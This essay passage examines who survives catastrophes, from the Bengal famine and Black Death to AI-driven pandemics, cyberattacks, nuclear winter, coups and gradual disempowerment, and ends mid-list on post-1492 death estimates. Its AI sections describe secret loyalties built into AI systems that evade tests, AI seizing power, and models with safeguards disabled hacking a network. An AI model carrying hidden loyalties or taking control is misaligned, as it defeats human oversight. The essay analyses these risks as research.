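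Kemp's case rests partly on who wrote the history. *The People's History of Collapse* points out that accounts of collapse usually draw on the records of emperors, nobles and other literate people. Farmers who no longer had to pay taxes to a palace left no written record of the change.

The same gap in the records limits the argument, because farmers who starved or died in raids left no inscriptions either. Evidence that later generations lived better doesn't show how many people died during the collapse. It is also hard to compare a ruler's loss of a palace with a villager's loss of a child. Kemp's finding is strongest as a claim about the people who lived after a collapse, and about relative loss of wealth and power.

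He doesn't expect a modern collapse to go as well. In a passage quoted in *Goliath, Where's David When We Need Him?*, he says people in the past could return to farming or hunting when an empire fell, but most people now have specialized jobs and depend on global infrastructure. Osterholm's point about food growers suggests this dependence would be greatest in rich countries, although cities in poor countries also rely on imported grain, fuel and medicine.

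### Starving while there is food

Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) describes another way that money affects who dies. Sen, an economist, argued that people starve when they cannot get enough food, which can happen even when there is enough of it around. He called what a person can obtain by growing, earning, trading or receiving aid that person's "entitlement". A rice farmer can eat from the harvest, but a barber has to sell haircuts to buy rice. If the price of rice doubles and customers stop paying for haircuts, the barber can starve even though the shops have plenty of rice.

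Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. He calculated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up prices, and traders and worried households hoarded grain. The price of rice in Calcutta more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, and farm labourers' wages did not keep up.

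Death rates varied with how people earned a living. Farm labourers, fishermen and rural craftsmen suffered badly. Sharecroppers were often nearly as poor, but they received their pay in rice and did better. The government and large employers supplied subsidized food to many workers in Calcutta, whose factories mattered to the war. Most of those who died on the city's streets had come from the countryside.

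Some historians dispute the figures. Mark Tauger has argued that a fungal disease ruined much more of the rice crop than official statistics recorded, so that Bengal really was short of food. If he is right, Sen was wrong about how the famine began. But a shortage doesn't by itself determine who goes hungry, and Tauger's criticism doesn't undermine Sen's explanation of who did.

### From these cases to AI

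As a rough rule, inequality grew in several of these disasters when the hazard spread slowly enough for people to protect themselves and the protection was for sale. It shrank when neither was true. Rich countries had about a year to develop and order COVID-19 vaccines, and rich Italian families had nearly three centuries to rewrite their wills. In 1347 nobody had warning or a remedy, and the survivors ended up more equal.

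The 1918 influenza is an exception to the rule. It spread around the world within months and there was no cure to buy, yet the death rate differed 31-fold between places. Over decades, people in rich countries had paid for better food and general health, which also happened to protect them from the flu. Spain and Mexico are exceptions too, because mass death without a remedy left labourers there no better off. The rule also fails when people turn down available protection, as many white Americans did.

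An AI catastrophe would therefore not necessarily harm everyone equally, even if it happened quickly. An engineered virus released without warning could still kill more people in places with more hunger and fewer nurses. An attack on payment or transport systems could cause a famine like Bengal's in cities with full warehouses, because people whose wages stopped would have no way to get the food. Any disaster that cut harvests, including the nuclear winters that climate scientists have modelled, would also raise the question of who could get food.

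Of the gains that followed past catastrophes, the rise in wages after the Black Death is the least likely to recur. Wages rose because landowners needed workers and could not replace those who had died. If AI systems and robots could do the work of the dead, the supply of labour would hardly fall, and the income would go to whoever owned the machines. A catastrophe that also destroyed the data centres would make human workers scarce again, but survivors who depended on AI systems for food and medicine might die before their wages rose.

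## Sudden AI catastrophes with survivors: what money would buy

Money can reduce people's exposure and vulnerability to a disaster or speed their recovery. AI researchers often discuss three sudden catastrophes that would leave survivors: an engineered pandemic, an attack on power and payment systems, and a nuclear war. Wealth would help in different ways in each, but in a nuclear war some of the richest countries could be among the worst places to live.

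### An engineered pandemic

AI could help a small group create and release a virus worse than any natural one. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient to global catastrophes. They found that richer countries with good hospitals, little corruption and high public trust tend to cope better with pandemics. The Global Health Security Index, a common measure of readiness, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. In the 2021 edition, the United States scored highest at 75.9, Somalia scored lowest at 16.0, and the average was 38.9.

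The separate kinds of protection are also unequal:

- **Isolation.** Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Fernando Saltiel put the share at about 13 percent across ten developing countries.
- **Protective equipment.** Masks are cheap until everyone needs them. By April 2020, according to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical goods, which hurt countries that made none.
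- **Vaccines.** African countries import about 99 percent of the vaccines they use, so they depend on other governments to let doses leave.
- **Intensive care.** Jason Phua and colleagues found in 2020 that high-income places in Asia typically had 12.3 critical care beds per 100,000 people, and poorer ones 2.3.

These figures describe a country's resources, which are a poor guide to how well it will use them. The United States had the best score and still did badly against COVID-19, which Jehn and colleagues attribute partly to weak political will and social cohesion. Geography also matters. Islands' excess death rate during that pandemic was about a third of the rate elsewhere, although their health systems generally scored worse.

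The advantages of wealth also take time to use. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 people and infections double every three days. After 60 days, more than 100 million people would have caught the virus. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but even that would be too late for most people. If isolation slowed the doubling time to ten days, only about 100,000 people would have caught the virus by day 100, and a vaccine could still save almost everyone.

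In a very fast pandemic, a rich country's laboratories would be useful only if its people could isolate first. Isolation depends on other people continuing to deliver food and run power stations. Jehn and colleagues note that a deadly enough pandemic could keep so many people away from work that the electricity grid failed. A lawyer working from home would then lose much of the protection her salary had bought.

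A long incubation period would also defeat these defences. HIV had spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981, because people usually feel well for years after infection. Governments do not close borders against a disease they haven't noticed, and wealthy people, who travel more, might be among the first to catch it. Money would help again once a treatment existed, as it did with HIV drugs.

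If an engineered virus spread slowly enough for people to respond, wealth would probably reduce their exposure and vulnerability and speed their recovery. If the virus were much faster or better hidden, remoteness might protect people more than income would. Jehn and colleagues say subsistence farmers and small remote communities might do comparatively well, although a remote village would have few nurses if the virus reached it.

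### An attack on power, payments and hospitals

When one part of modern infrastructure fails, other parts that depend on it fail too. When the electricity goes off, water pumps stop, phone masts run out of battery power within hours and shops cannot take card payments. Engineers need working communications to restart a grid, so losing the phone network can prolong the blackout. Hospitals have generators, but generators need fuel, and the companies that deliver it need power, phones and a way to get paid.

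Shared software can carry a failure across borders. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that it wiped out the computers that controlled access to the network of Maersk, a Danish shipping company. One copy of the data Maersk needed to rebuild survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the computer that held it before the attack.

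AI could make such attacks easier. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened simulated network without human help in every completed run.

Rich societies are more exposed to this hazard in several ways. Jehn and colleagues conclude that the more a society relies on digital technology, the more it loses when that technology fails. Ukraine was able to switch its grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks, but operators of more modern grids may be unable to do the same. High-yield farms would lose the fertilizer and pesticide they depend on, while farms that already use little of either would produce about as much food as before. The roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa without electricity at home would not lose household power if grids failed.

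But many poor people depend on the same systems. Most Kenyan adults use mobile money, and a failure of the main service would leave a street trader unable to buy stock or feed her family. People without electricity at home may still need a clinic with a working refrigerator. Rich countries can pay for better cyber defences, so they may stop some attacks that would succeed elsewhere. Because they depend more on these systems, a successful attack would disrupt them more, but they wouldn't necessarily suffer more attacks.

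Access to backup power depends more on money. A well-equipped private hospital has generators and fuel contracts, and a wealthy household can buy solar panels and batteries. The WHO and its partners reported in 2023 that only half of hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa had reliable electricity even in normal times. Some of the others have more practice at working through power cuts, but their ventilators still need electricity.

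Even a short blackout can kill people in a rich city. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where power returned within about a day. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria knocked out the whole grid in September 2017, and some homes had no electricity for almost a year.

*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated that Puerto Rico had 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the storm. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the risk of death rose across the island for the first two months, but rose most and stayed high longest in the poorest areas. At the end of February 2018, people in the poorest group of municipalities were still dying at 1.5 times the expected rate, according to figures quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly.

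The storm therefore harmed people in both rich and poor towns at first, and wealth mattered most during recovery. These figures combine deaths from the hurricane itself with deaths from the loss of power, water and roads, so we cannot tell from them how many people the blackout killed. A separate household survey suggests that lost services contributed to many deaths. It produced an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, a third of them attributed to delayed or interrupted health care (Fortune, 2018). However, the survey was small, and its margin of error ran from about 800 to 8,500 deaths.

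Countries would probably recover unequally too. Large power transformers can take years to deliver, and after a worldwide attack rich governments could outbid poor ones for them. Poor countries also have fewer engineers to spare and less money to support people while they wait. Although the first week of an attack on infrastructure could be worse in Stockholm than in rural Malawi, the people still without power a year later would more likely be in Malawi's cities.

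### Nuclear war and the food supply

AI could contribute to a nuclear war by raising a false alarm, breaking into military systems or leaving leaders less time to check a warning. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human could still make that decision based on false information from a machine.

Wherever the war started, it could affect food supplies in countries that no bomb had hit. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated these effects in a 2022 paper in Nature Food. In their calculation, smoke from burning cities carries soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, so it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes how the team modelled six wars that cooled the surface by between 1 and 16°C,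 and calculated how the colder, darker weather would affect crops and fisheries.

The team then worked out how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped. They assumed that people would eat some of the crops now used for fuel and animal feed, and would waste less food. The table combines figures from Scientific American and Cosmos' *A nuclear war could starve five billion people*.

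| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in world calorie production | Direct deaths | People who could starve within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 5 | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest | 47 | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 150 | 90% | 360 million | 5 billion |

In the largest war, most countries could keep fewer than a quarter of their people alive until the end of the second year. Countries far from the equator, with short growing seasons, would lose the most food. Britain's food supply would fall more sharply than India's. France would do fairly well in the smaller wars because it could keep the large amount of food it normally exports. Australia and New Zealand could feed their populations even in the largest war.

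These are estimates of how many people the remaining food could support, not of who within a country would get it. Amartya Sen's work on famine suggests that who got food would depend largely on income and political influence, unless governments rationed it.

### Disputes about soot and trade

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a long split between university scientists, who mostly predict severe cooling, and scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories, who doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their position. But nobody knows how well modern cities would burn, so the uncertainty is real.

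The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) also found large uncertainties about fires and smoke, but did no new modelling to resolve them. It criticized some earlier studies for assuming that countries would use their entire arsenals, and considered it more likely that they would use about half. A smaller exchange would probably produce less soot, so Xia's figure of five billion is better read as a severe case than as a forecast.

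Later research on food has produced both better and worse scenarios. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, which Jehn wrote for a UN panel, describes a 2024 study in which Morgan Rivers and colleagues found that continued trade and a rapid switch to other foods, such as seaweed, could prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. Other researchers estimate that losing fertilizer and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70 percent, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. Jehn thinks the main obstacles to feeding everyone are political, because export bans could spread from country to country.

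Trade could prevent famine and also change who goes hungry. A rich importer such as Japan could outbid poorer importers if food remained for sale, but it could not buy enough at any price if every country kept its own food. American households spend about 7 percent of their budgets on food at home, and Nigerian households about 59 percent. If prices tripled, the same food would take about 20 percent of the American budget and 177 percent of the Nigerian one. The National Academies warn that trade could shift the largest shortages to countries with high poverty and hunger, even though the worst crop losses may be in northern countries.

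### Which countries could feed themselves

Australia is the country most often described as resilient in the research Jehn and colleagues reviewed. For catastrophes that block sunlight, they think the next best places may be New Zealand, Argentina and Brazil, followed by countries such as Uruguay and Chile. Several of these are much poorer than Britain or Germany. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands also grow more food than they need, although they could not maintain an industrial economy on their own.

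New Zealand shows how much surplus food an exporter could have even after a poor harvest. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* uses scenarios in which the country's crop yields fall by 8 to 61 percent and all trade ends. Nick Wilson and colleagues calculated in 2023 that New Zealand's main food exports normally contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat. After a 61 percent loss, that food would still contain about 1.5 times as much. Growing and moving it would be harder without trade, because New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its petrol and diesel.

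Wealth therefore does not reliably make people safer in this scenario. The United States, Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and their NATO allies could be drawn into a war. Rich cities in these countries would be likely targets, and their surviving residents would face some of the worst cooling. Some poorer countries also have nuclear weapons. A war between India and Pakistan would directly kill tens of millions of people, most of them poor by American standards. A person's chance of living through the first day would depend mostly on where the bombs fell. Over the following years, money could save a person in a country that had food to sell or could still import it.

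### Bunkers and other refuges

Some rich people have prepared for these events. In *Survival of the Richest*, Douglas Rushkoff describes being paid to speak to five very wealthy men from the hedge fund business. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. One had almost finished building an underground bunker and wanted to know how to keep control of his guards after "the event", their term for a collapse caused by anything from a virus to a cyberattack.

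The men expected to need guards against mobs, but realized that they could not pay the guards once money was worthless. They considered putting locks on the food that only they could open, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots. Rushkoff advised them to treat their staff well now. He does not name the men, so nobody can check his account, and five people are too few to show what the rich in general believe. But private refuges do have the weakness he describes, because their owners would need other people's loyalty just when their wealth stopped securing it.

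Better-documented cases suggest that some preparation is common, but they don't show how well it would work. Sam Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California he could fly to. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* reports that the very rich are spending heavily on disaster preparations. Peter Thiel got New Zealand citizenship in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, but a local council later rejected his plan for a lodge built into a hillside. An article in The Conversation describes the lodge as bunker-like, but expresses doubt that Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires who buy remote land are mainly preparing for disaster.

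Stored food is a small part of the cost of a shelter. An adult needs roughly 0.6 kilograms of dry grain and beans a day, so 20 people would need about nine tonnes for two years, which would cost about $9,000 at a dollar a kilogram. Water, air filters, spare parts and medical care are harder to provide, and stored medical supplies can't replace a surgeon. A family that brings guards, a doctor and an engineer must also house those workers' families, or the workers will probably leave.

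Refuges can be public. Swiss law has long required shelters, so the country has about nine million shelter places, enough for nearly its whole population. A Swiss cleaner may therefore have better protection from fallout than a rich New Yorker. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that building special refuges would add little to humanity's chance of surviving most catastrophes, partly because submarine crews and isolated peoples already live apart from everyone else.

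A private bunker would probably be most useful if power and payment systems failed for weeks or months, since its owner could wait inside while other people repaired the grid. In a pandemic, it would work only if everyone entered before catching the virus and nobody came or went afterward. If the virus had a long incubation period, nobody would know when to close the door. After a nuclear war, a few weeks underground could protect people from the most dangerous fallout, but the cold could last for a decade, and during that time a working farm in Uruguay might be more useful than a bunker in Connecticut.

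## Catastrophes of lost power: would anyone be spared?

Some AI catastrophes might kill few people at first but leave most people without influence over their economy and government. Writers on AI safety call this disempowerment, and count it as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. A bunker would protect its owner's life but not their vote, job or property. Who would lose, and whether anyone would gain, depends on how the disempowerment happened.

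### Seizure of power by a small group

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought describe how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Rulers have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to carry out their orders and officials to run the state.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to protesters' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

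AI could remove this check in four steps:

1. A government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems because they are cheaper and faster.
2. Somebody makes the systems obey one person or a small group. A head of state might order this openly, or a developer might build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect.
3. The group uses the systems to seize communications and government buildings and to arrest its rivals.
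4. It stays in power because its machines do not desert, strike or talk to journalists.

Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people at an AI company could have sole use of the most capable models, which could plan, hack and design weapons for them. Such a group might not need a whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene.

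Some powerful people would gain from such a coup, so this risk doesn't threaten everyone. But most privileged people would not gain. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. After an AI-enabled coup, rich people outside the ruling group would keep their money only as long as the rulers let them, though they might be able to leave more easily than others.

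People who already live under autocrats still have some power to lose. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy, estimated that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. People who can't vote their rulers out rely more on strikes, uprisings and soldiers who refuse to shoot, and an army of obedient machines would make all of these less effective.

An obvious objection is that armies still consist mainly of people. Generals, judges and legislators also have good reason to reject systems that obey one person, since they would be among the first that person removed. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best models. With these safeguards, AI soldiers might be harder to recruit for a coup than human ones, but governments would have to adopt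 the safeguards before giving AI systems control of weapons.

The plotters might not win either. One commenter in the paper's online discussion points out that to seize power, they would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have made it very easy for them to take over.

### When firms and states stop needing people

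*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. In its scenario, companies replace workers, and later managers, with AI to avoid losing business to competitors that do. Wages then make up less of the economy, so governments collect less tax from workers and more from companies that use AI. As AI also takes over office work and policing, governments depend less on people's work and consent.

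Culture changes as well. Societies whose ideas stopped people from working or raising children have tended to lose out to others. Once the economy runs without people, ideas that harm them can spread more easily, and AI will produce much of what people read and watch. These changes reinforce each other. For example, a public that has come to trust AI more than politicians will object less when a ministry hands its decisions to AI.

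Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually disempower everyone, including the executives who began it. Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want and earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. Most people would lose power, but capital owners, top executives and heads of state would keep it. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, so they could coordinate and ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that an extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as a scenario in which developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what they want but everyone still loses power.

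Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power without having real control. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. A president or chief executive who approved whatever AI systems recommended could become a similar figurehead. The comparison has a weakness, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688. Modern leaders who saw that they were losing power might fight to keep it too.

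The two accounts disagree about the last people to lose power, but both imply that people who live on wages would lose their bargaining power before people who live on investments.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the danger, but none that slows it. People react to what they expect, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore set off protests, bans or serious social conflict before the AI exists.

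The spread of opposition to data centres in 2026 fits this objection. But resistance may work only for a limited time, since a strike puts no pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. A violent conflict over AI would also have victims.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explain why governments might stop looking after people they no longer need. They argue that powerful organizations invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organizations' hold on power. AI that could do everyone's work would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

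They model their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little revenue from educating its people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

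Norway avoided the resource curse. It has saved its oil money in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. When companies found oil there in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with working courts and little corruption. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with relatively strong democracies avoided the damage. This suggests that good institutions can prevent an intelligence curse if they are in place first.

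Norway is an imperfect test, though. Only about 30 percent of its government's revenue comes from oil, so the state still needs its people's work and taxes. No country has shown that a democracy can last when the state needs neither.

Oman did well without democracy. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would do so again, because AI surveillance and armed drones would give them less reason to fear one.

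The curse may well be weaker than they expect. Democracies already support many pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, partly because those people and their relatives vote. Competition between AI companies could also keep prices low enough that nobody would collect profits on the scale of oil money.

But the comparison with oil is too optimistic in one way for most of the Global South. Norway and Congo have oil or minerals in their own territory, while the largest AI companies are in the United States and China. Even an honest government in Malawi might have no AI profits to share. UNDP fears that poor countries will stop catching up with rich ones, and *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives another reason they might. Poor countries have gained ground because imported machines made their underused labour more productive, and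 this growth would slow or end if machines replaced labour entirely. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with, unless it had resources that an automated economy needed.

Losing power would not necessarily make people poor. Laine's earlier essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners. If their wealth doubled every six months for eight years, the gift would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth. The poorest people would gain the most relative to what they have now, but they would depend on donors they could not vote out or bargain with. In 2025 the US government closed its main foreign aid agency, and the people who relied on that aid had no say in the decision.

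### Losing credit and contracts before losing work

Some people could lose their place in the economy while their work is still useful. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) expect AI systems to increasingly decide who gets loans, insurance, supply contracts and public services. These systems favour people they can check, such as those with a stable identity, traceable payments and work that is easy to measure. The paper's term for such people is "machine-legible". Others become economically invisible, especially informal workers and small producers in the Global South.

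A woman who sells maize for cash might apply for a loan and be rejected because the lender's software finds no record of her sales. She then buys less stock, sells less and misses the chance to build a repayment record, so her next application is no stronger. An insurer and a government farm programme might turn her down for the same reason. All of this could happen even though no machine has taken her job and her customers still want maize.

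This would not affect everyone in a poor country. Lechuga López and Lara expect elites in the Global South to stay included because they have capital, good infrastructure and contacts abroad. A Lagos lawyer with foreign clients and a long credit history could do better than ever while the maize seller nearby lost business. By the same logic, a Memphis cleaner paid in cash could be nearly as invisible as a street trader in Lagos.

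The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that about two billion people worked informally. If AI systems permanently shut out a large part of that group, the harm would be large enough to be a catastrophe. Lechuga López and Lara think the most likely future is a more extreme version of the present, in which exclusion grows slowly without a clear break. They also describe a worse future, in which rich countries no longer need even to exploit poor people's labour. Colonial rule was brutal, but it depended on the people it exploited, which gave them some leverage.

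So far, little direct evidence supports the hypothesis. The paper's only data are maps of income per person, corruption and population, which show that most people live in countries with less money and weaker institutions. The maps do not show whether AI has refused anyone a loan or whether one refusal leads to others.

Research on older digital systems supports part of the argument. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues ran a large randomized trial of a rule requiring people to prove their identity by fingerprint to collect subsidized food. The rule reduced the food received by people who had not already registered a digital ID by about 10 percent. The trial involved no advanced AI, but it shows that requiring digital proof of identity can exclude people who are entitled to help.

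By contrast, Tavneet Suri and colleagues found a benefit from M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that uses people's phone and mobile money records to decide whether to lend to them. People who just qualified for a loan were about 6 percentage points less likely to cut spending after a setback, such as an illness, than people who just missed the cutoff. Many of those who qualified would have had trouble borrowing from an ordinary bank. Software can therefore bring people into the financial system if it accepts the kinds of records they have.

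### How long owners would keep their position

AI systems might also take control from everyone, rich and poor. If a hostile AI did this suddenly, wealth would immediately stop protecting its owners. A share in a company is a claim that courts and police enforce, and a bank balance is an entry in a computer. An AI that controlled the computers and the weapons would not need to honour either. Nobody would gain unless the AI had a reason to favour particular people.

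Owners might fare better in a slow and peaceful loss of control. Trammell argues that, once machines can do all work, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini index of income could reach about 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar future in which social mobility has ended and children's position depends on their parents' wealth.

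The group of secure owners would be small even in a rich country. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own home. Trammell expects ordinary houses to gain little value from automation, so many people who now feel comfortably middle-class could fall far behind shareholders.

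The AI researcher Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that even the shareholders would eventually lose their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without a revolution. Most of the growth came from factories and railways, and much of the profit went to the newcomers who built them. Owners of today's companies could similarly miss out on the industries AI creates. They would also struggle to supervise companies run by AI systems that were faster and better informed than them.

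When growth is fast, losing even a small part of profits to AI systems can matter a great deal. Suppose people own all the capital at first and the economy doubles ten times. If owners keep only half of the growth their capital produces and AI systems keep the rest, the human share of capital falls to about 6 percent. If owners keep 99 percent of the growth, their share is still about 95 percent. Even with a 6 percent share, people would be about 58 times as rich as when they started, which is why Beren thinks living standards could rise while human control disappears.

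Trammell and Beren differ mainly over whether AI systems could own anything. Trammell assumes that AI remains property and that the law protects its owners. Beren imagines AI systems that build up their own capital, but sees little economic reason to create them when obedient systems would be more useful. Independent systems might still appear through mistakes, hostile acts or companies slowly giving their AI more freedom.

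The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is more pessimistic than either. Even if AI systems do what their users want, he expects people to keep handing them power until AI controls the future and most of its resources. He doubts that humans would survive that for long. Beren expects the transition to take decades or even centuries, but he made that estimate in 2024, and it may be too long given how much AI has improved since.

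Even in Beren's version, people would lose their positions at different times. When power looms spread through Britain in the early nineteenth century, handloom weavers' pay collapsed within a generation, while the great landowners kept much of their wealth and influence for most of the century. If AI follows this pattern, a data worker in Nairobi could lose her income decades before an AI investor loses control of his fortune.

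## The argument that the catastrophe has already happened

People who warn of catastrophe usually place it in the future. Many Indigenous writers reply that their peoples have already been through one, when Europeans colonized their lands, and that they still live with its effects. These writers have developed this argument mostly in response to warnings about climate change.

### The Potawatomi and their ancestors' dystopia

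The philosopher Kyle Whyte is a member of the Potawatomi, an Indigenous people of North America's Great Lakes. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured under colonialism what other people dread most about climate change: ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crash, relocation and cultural disintegration.

The Potawatomi removals are his main example of relocation. In the autumn of 1838, militia marched about 860 Potawatomi some 660 miles from Indiana to what is now Kansas. More than 40 died on the way, most of them children. Many of the survivors and their descendants later moved again, to Oklahoma. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer points out that removal moved people to a different climate and cut them off from the plants and animals they had lived with for centuries. She sees today's warming as the second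 time her people have been forced to adapt to a new climate.

Whyte and Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, think that losing access to an important local plant or animal is comparable to its extinction. Whyte adds in *Our Ancestors’ Dystopia Now* (2016) that Indigenous conservationists tend to focus more on the particular plants and animals their communities have relationships with than on the general prospect of extinctions.

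The Anishinaabe also lost a way of governing themselves. Authority had shifted among clans, villages and councils as people followed the seasons. The United States claimed the land, suppressed this system and dismissed women's leadership. Whyte thinks ancestors from the early nineteenth century would see the present as dystopian science fiction, in which their descendants have little control over their own lands and most of their neighbours have never heard of the Anishinaabe.

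This comparison relies on what Whyte calls spiraling time. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, which suggests to him that people live alongside past and future relatives. They can ask what their ancestors would make of the present and what their descendants will wish they had done, and use the answers as a guide. Whyte guesses that the ancestors would be less surprised by the missing animals than by women's loss of power, the lack of consent and trust between peoples, and how little animals count in human decisions.

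Whyte admits that the historical sources are limited and often biased, and that the ancestors had many flaws. "Our ancestors' dystopia" is therefore a judgement of the present by an older standard, not a measure of how much worse life has become. He applies the same exercise to settlers, whose ancestors would have found today's North America a fantasy come true because their descendants can use the land without having to bargain with powerful Indigenous nations.

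### Apocalypse, aftermath and shockwave

Lawrence Gross, an Anishinaabe scholar of religion, writes that Native Americans saw their worlds end, but "Indians survived the apocalypse." He dates the end of the Anishinaabe world to the early twentieth century and says that it left a "postapocalypse stress syndrome", something like post-traumatic stress across a whole society. Individuals suffer, and the families, religious practices and governments that would normally help them recover have been weakened too.

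The Anishinaabe novelist Waubgeshig Rice learned a similar history from his grandmother. In Open Book's *Telling and Writing the End of the World*, he describes how the new authorities cut down the mainland forest, took children from the island where his people lived and punished adults for holding ceremonies. Grace Dillon, who edited an anthology of Indigenous science fiction, calls the setting of many such stories a "post-Native Apocalypse". The disaster has already happened, and the characters are working out how to live well after it.

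Heather Davis and Zoe Todd (2017), in *On the Importance of a Date, or Decolonizing the Anthropocene*, compare colonialism to a seismic shockwave. It has spread for five centuries, destroying laws, languages and ecosystems, and is now reaching the countries that started it in the form of climate change. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch defined by human influence on the planet. A working group of geologists wanted it to begin in the mid-twentieth century. Davis and Todd preferred 1610, because the later date makes all of humanity look equally responsible. (Geologists rejected the whole proposal in 2024.)

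In a 2020 article, *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury asked whose world people mean by "the end of the world". According to Joe Davidson's *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024), they argue that such talk often presents the fears of prosperous people in the Global North as everyone's. In *Earth beyond repair*, Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan found a related pattern in American films about floods, nuclear war and overpopulation, which attribute disaster to the frailty of all humans and so avoid blaming anyone in particular.

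### How many people died after 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492, so scholars work backwards from later records, and their methods give very different totals:

- Alfred Kroeber added up estimates for each people in 1939 and got 8.4 million. Many of his figures came from long after the first epidemics, so they probably missed much of the loss.
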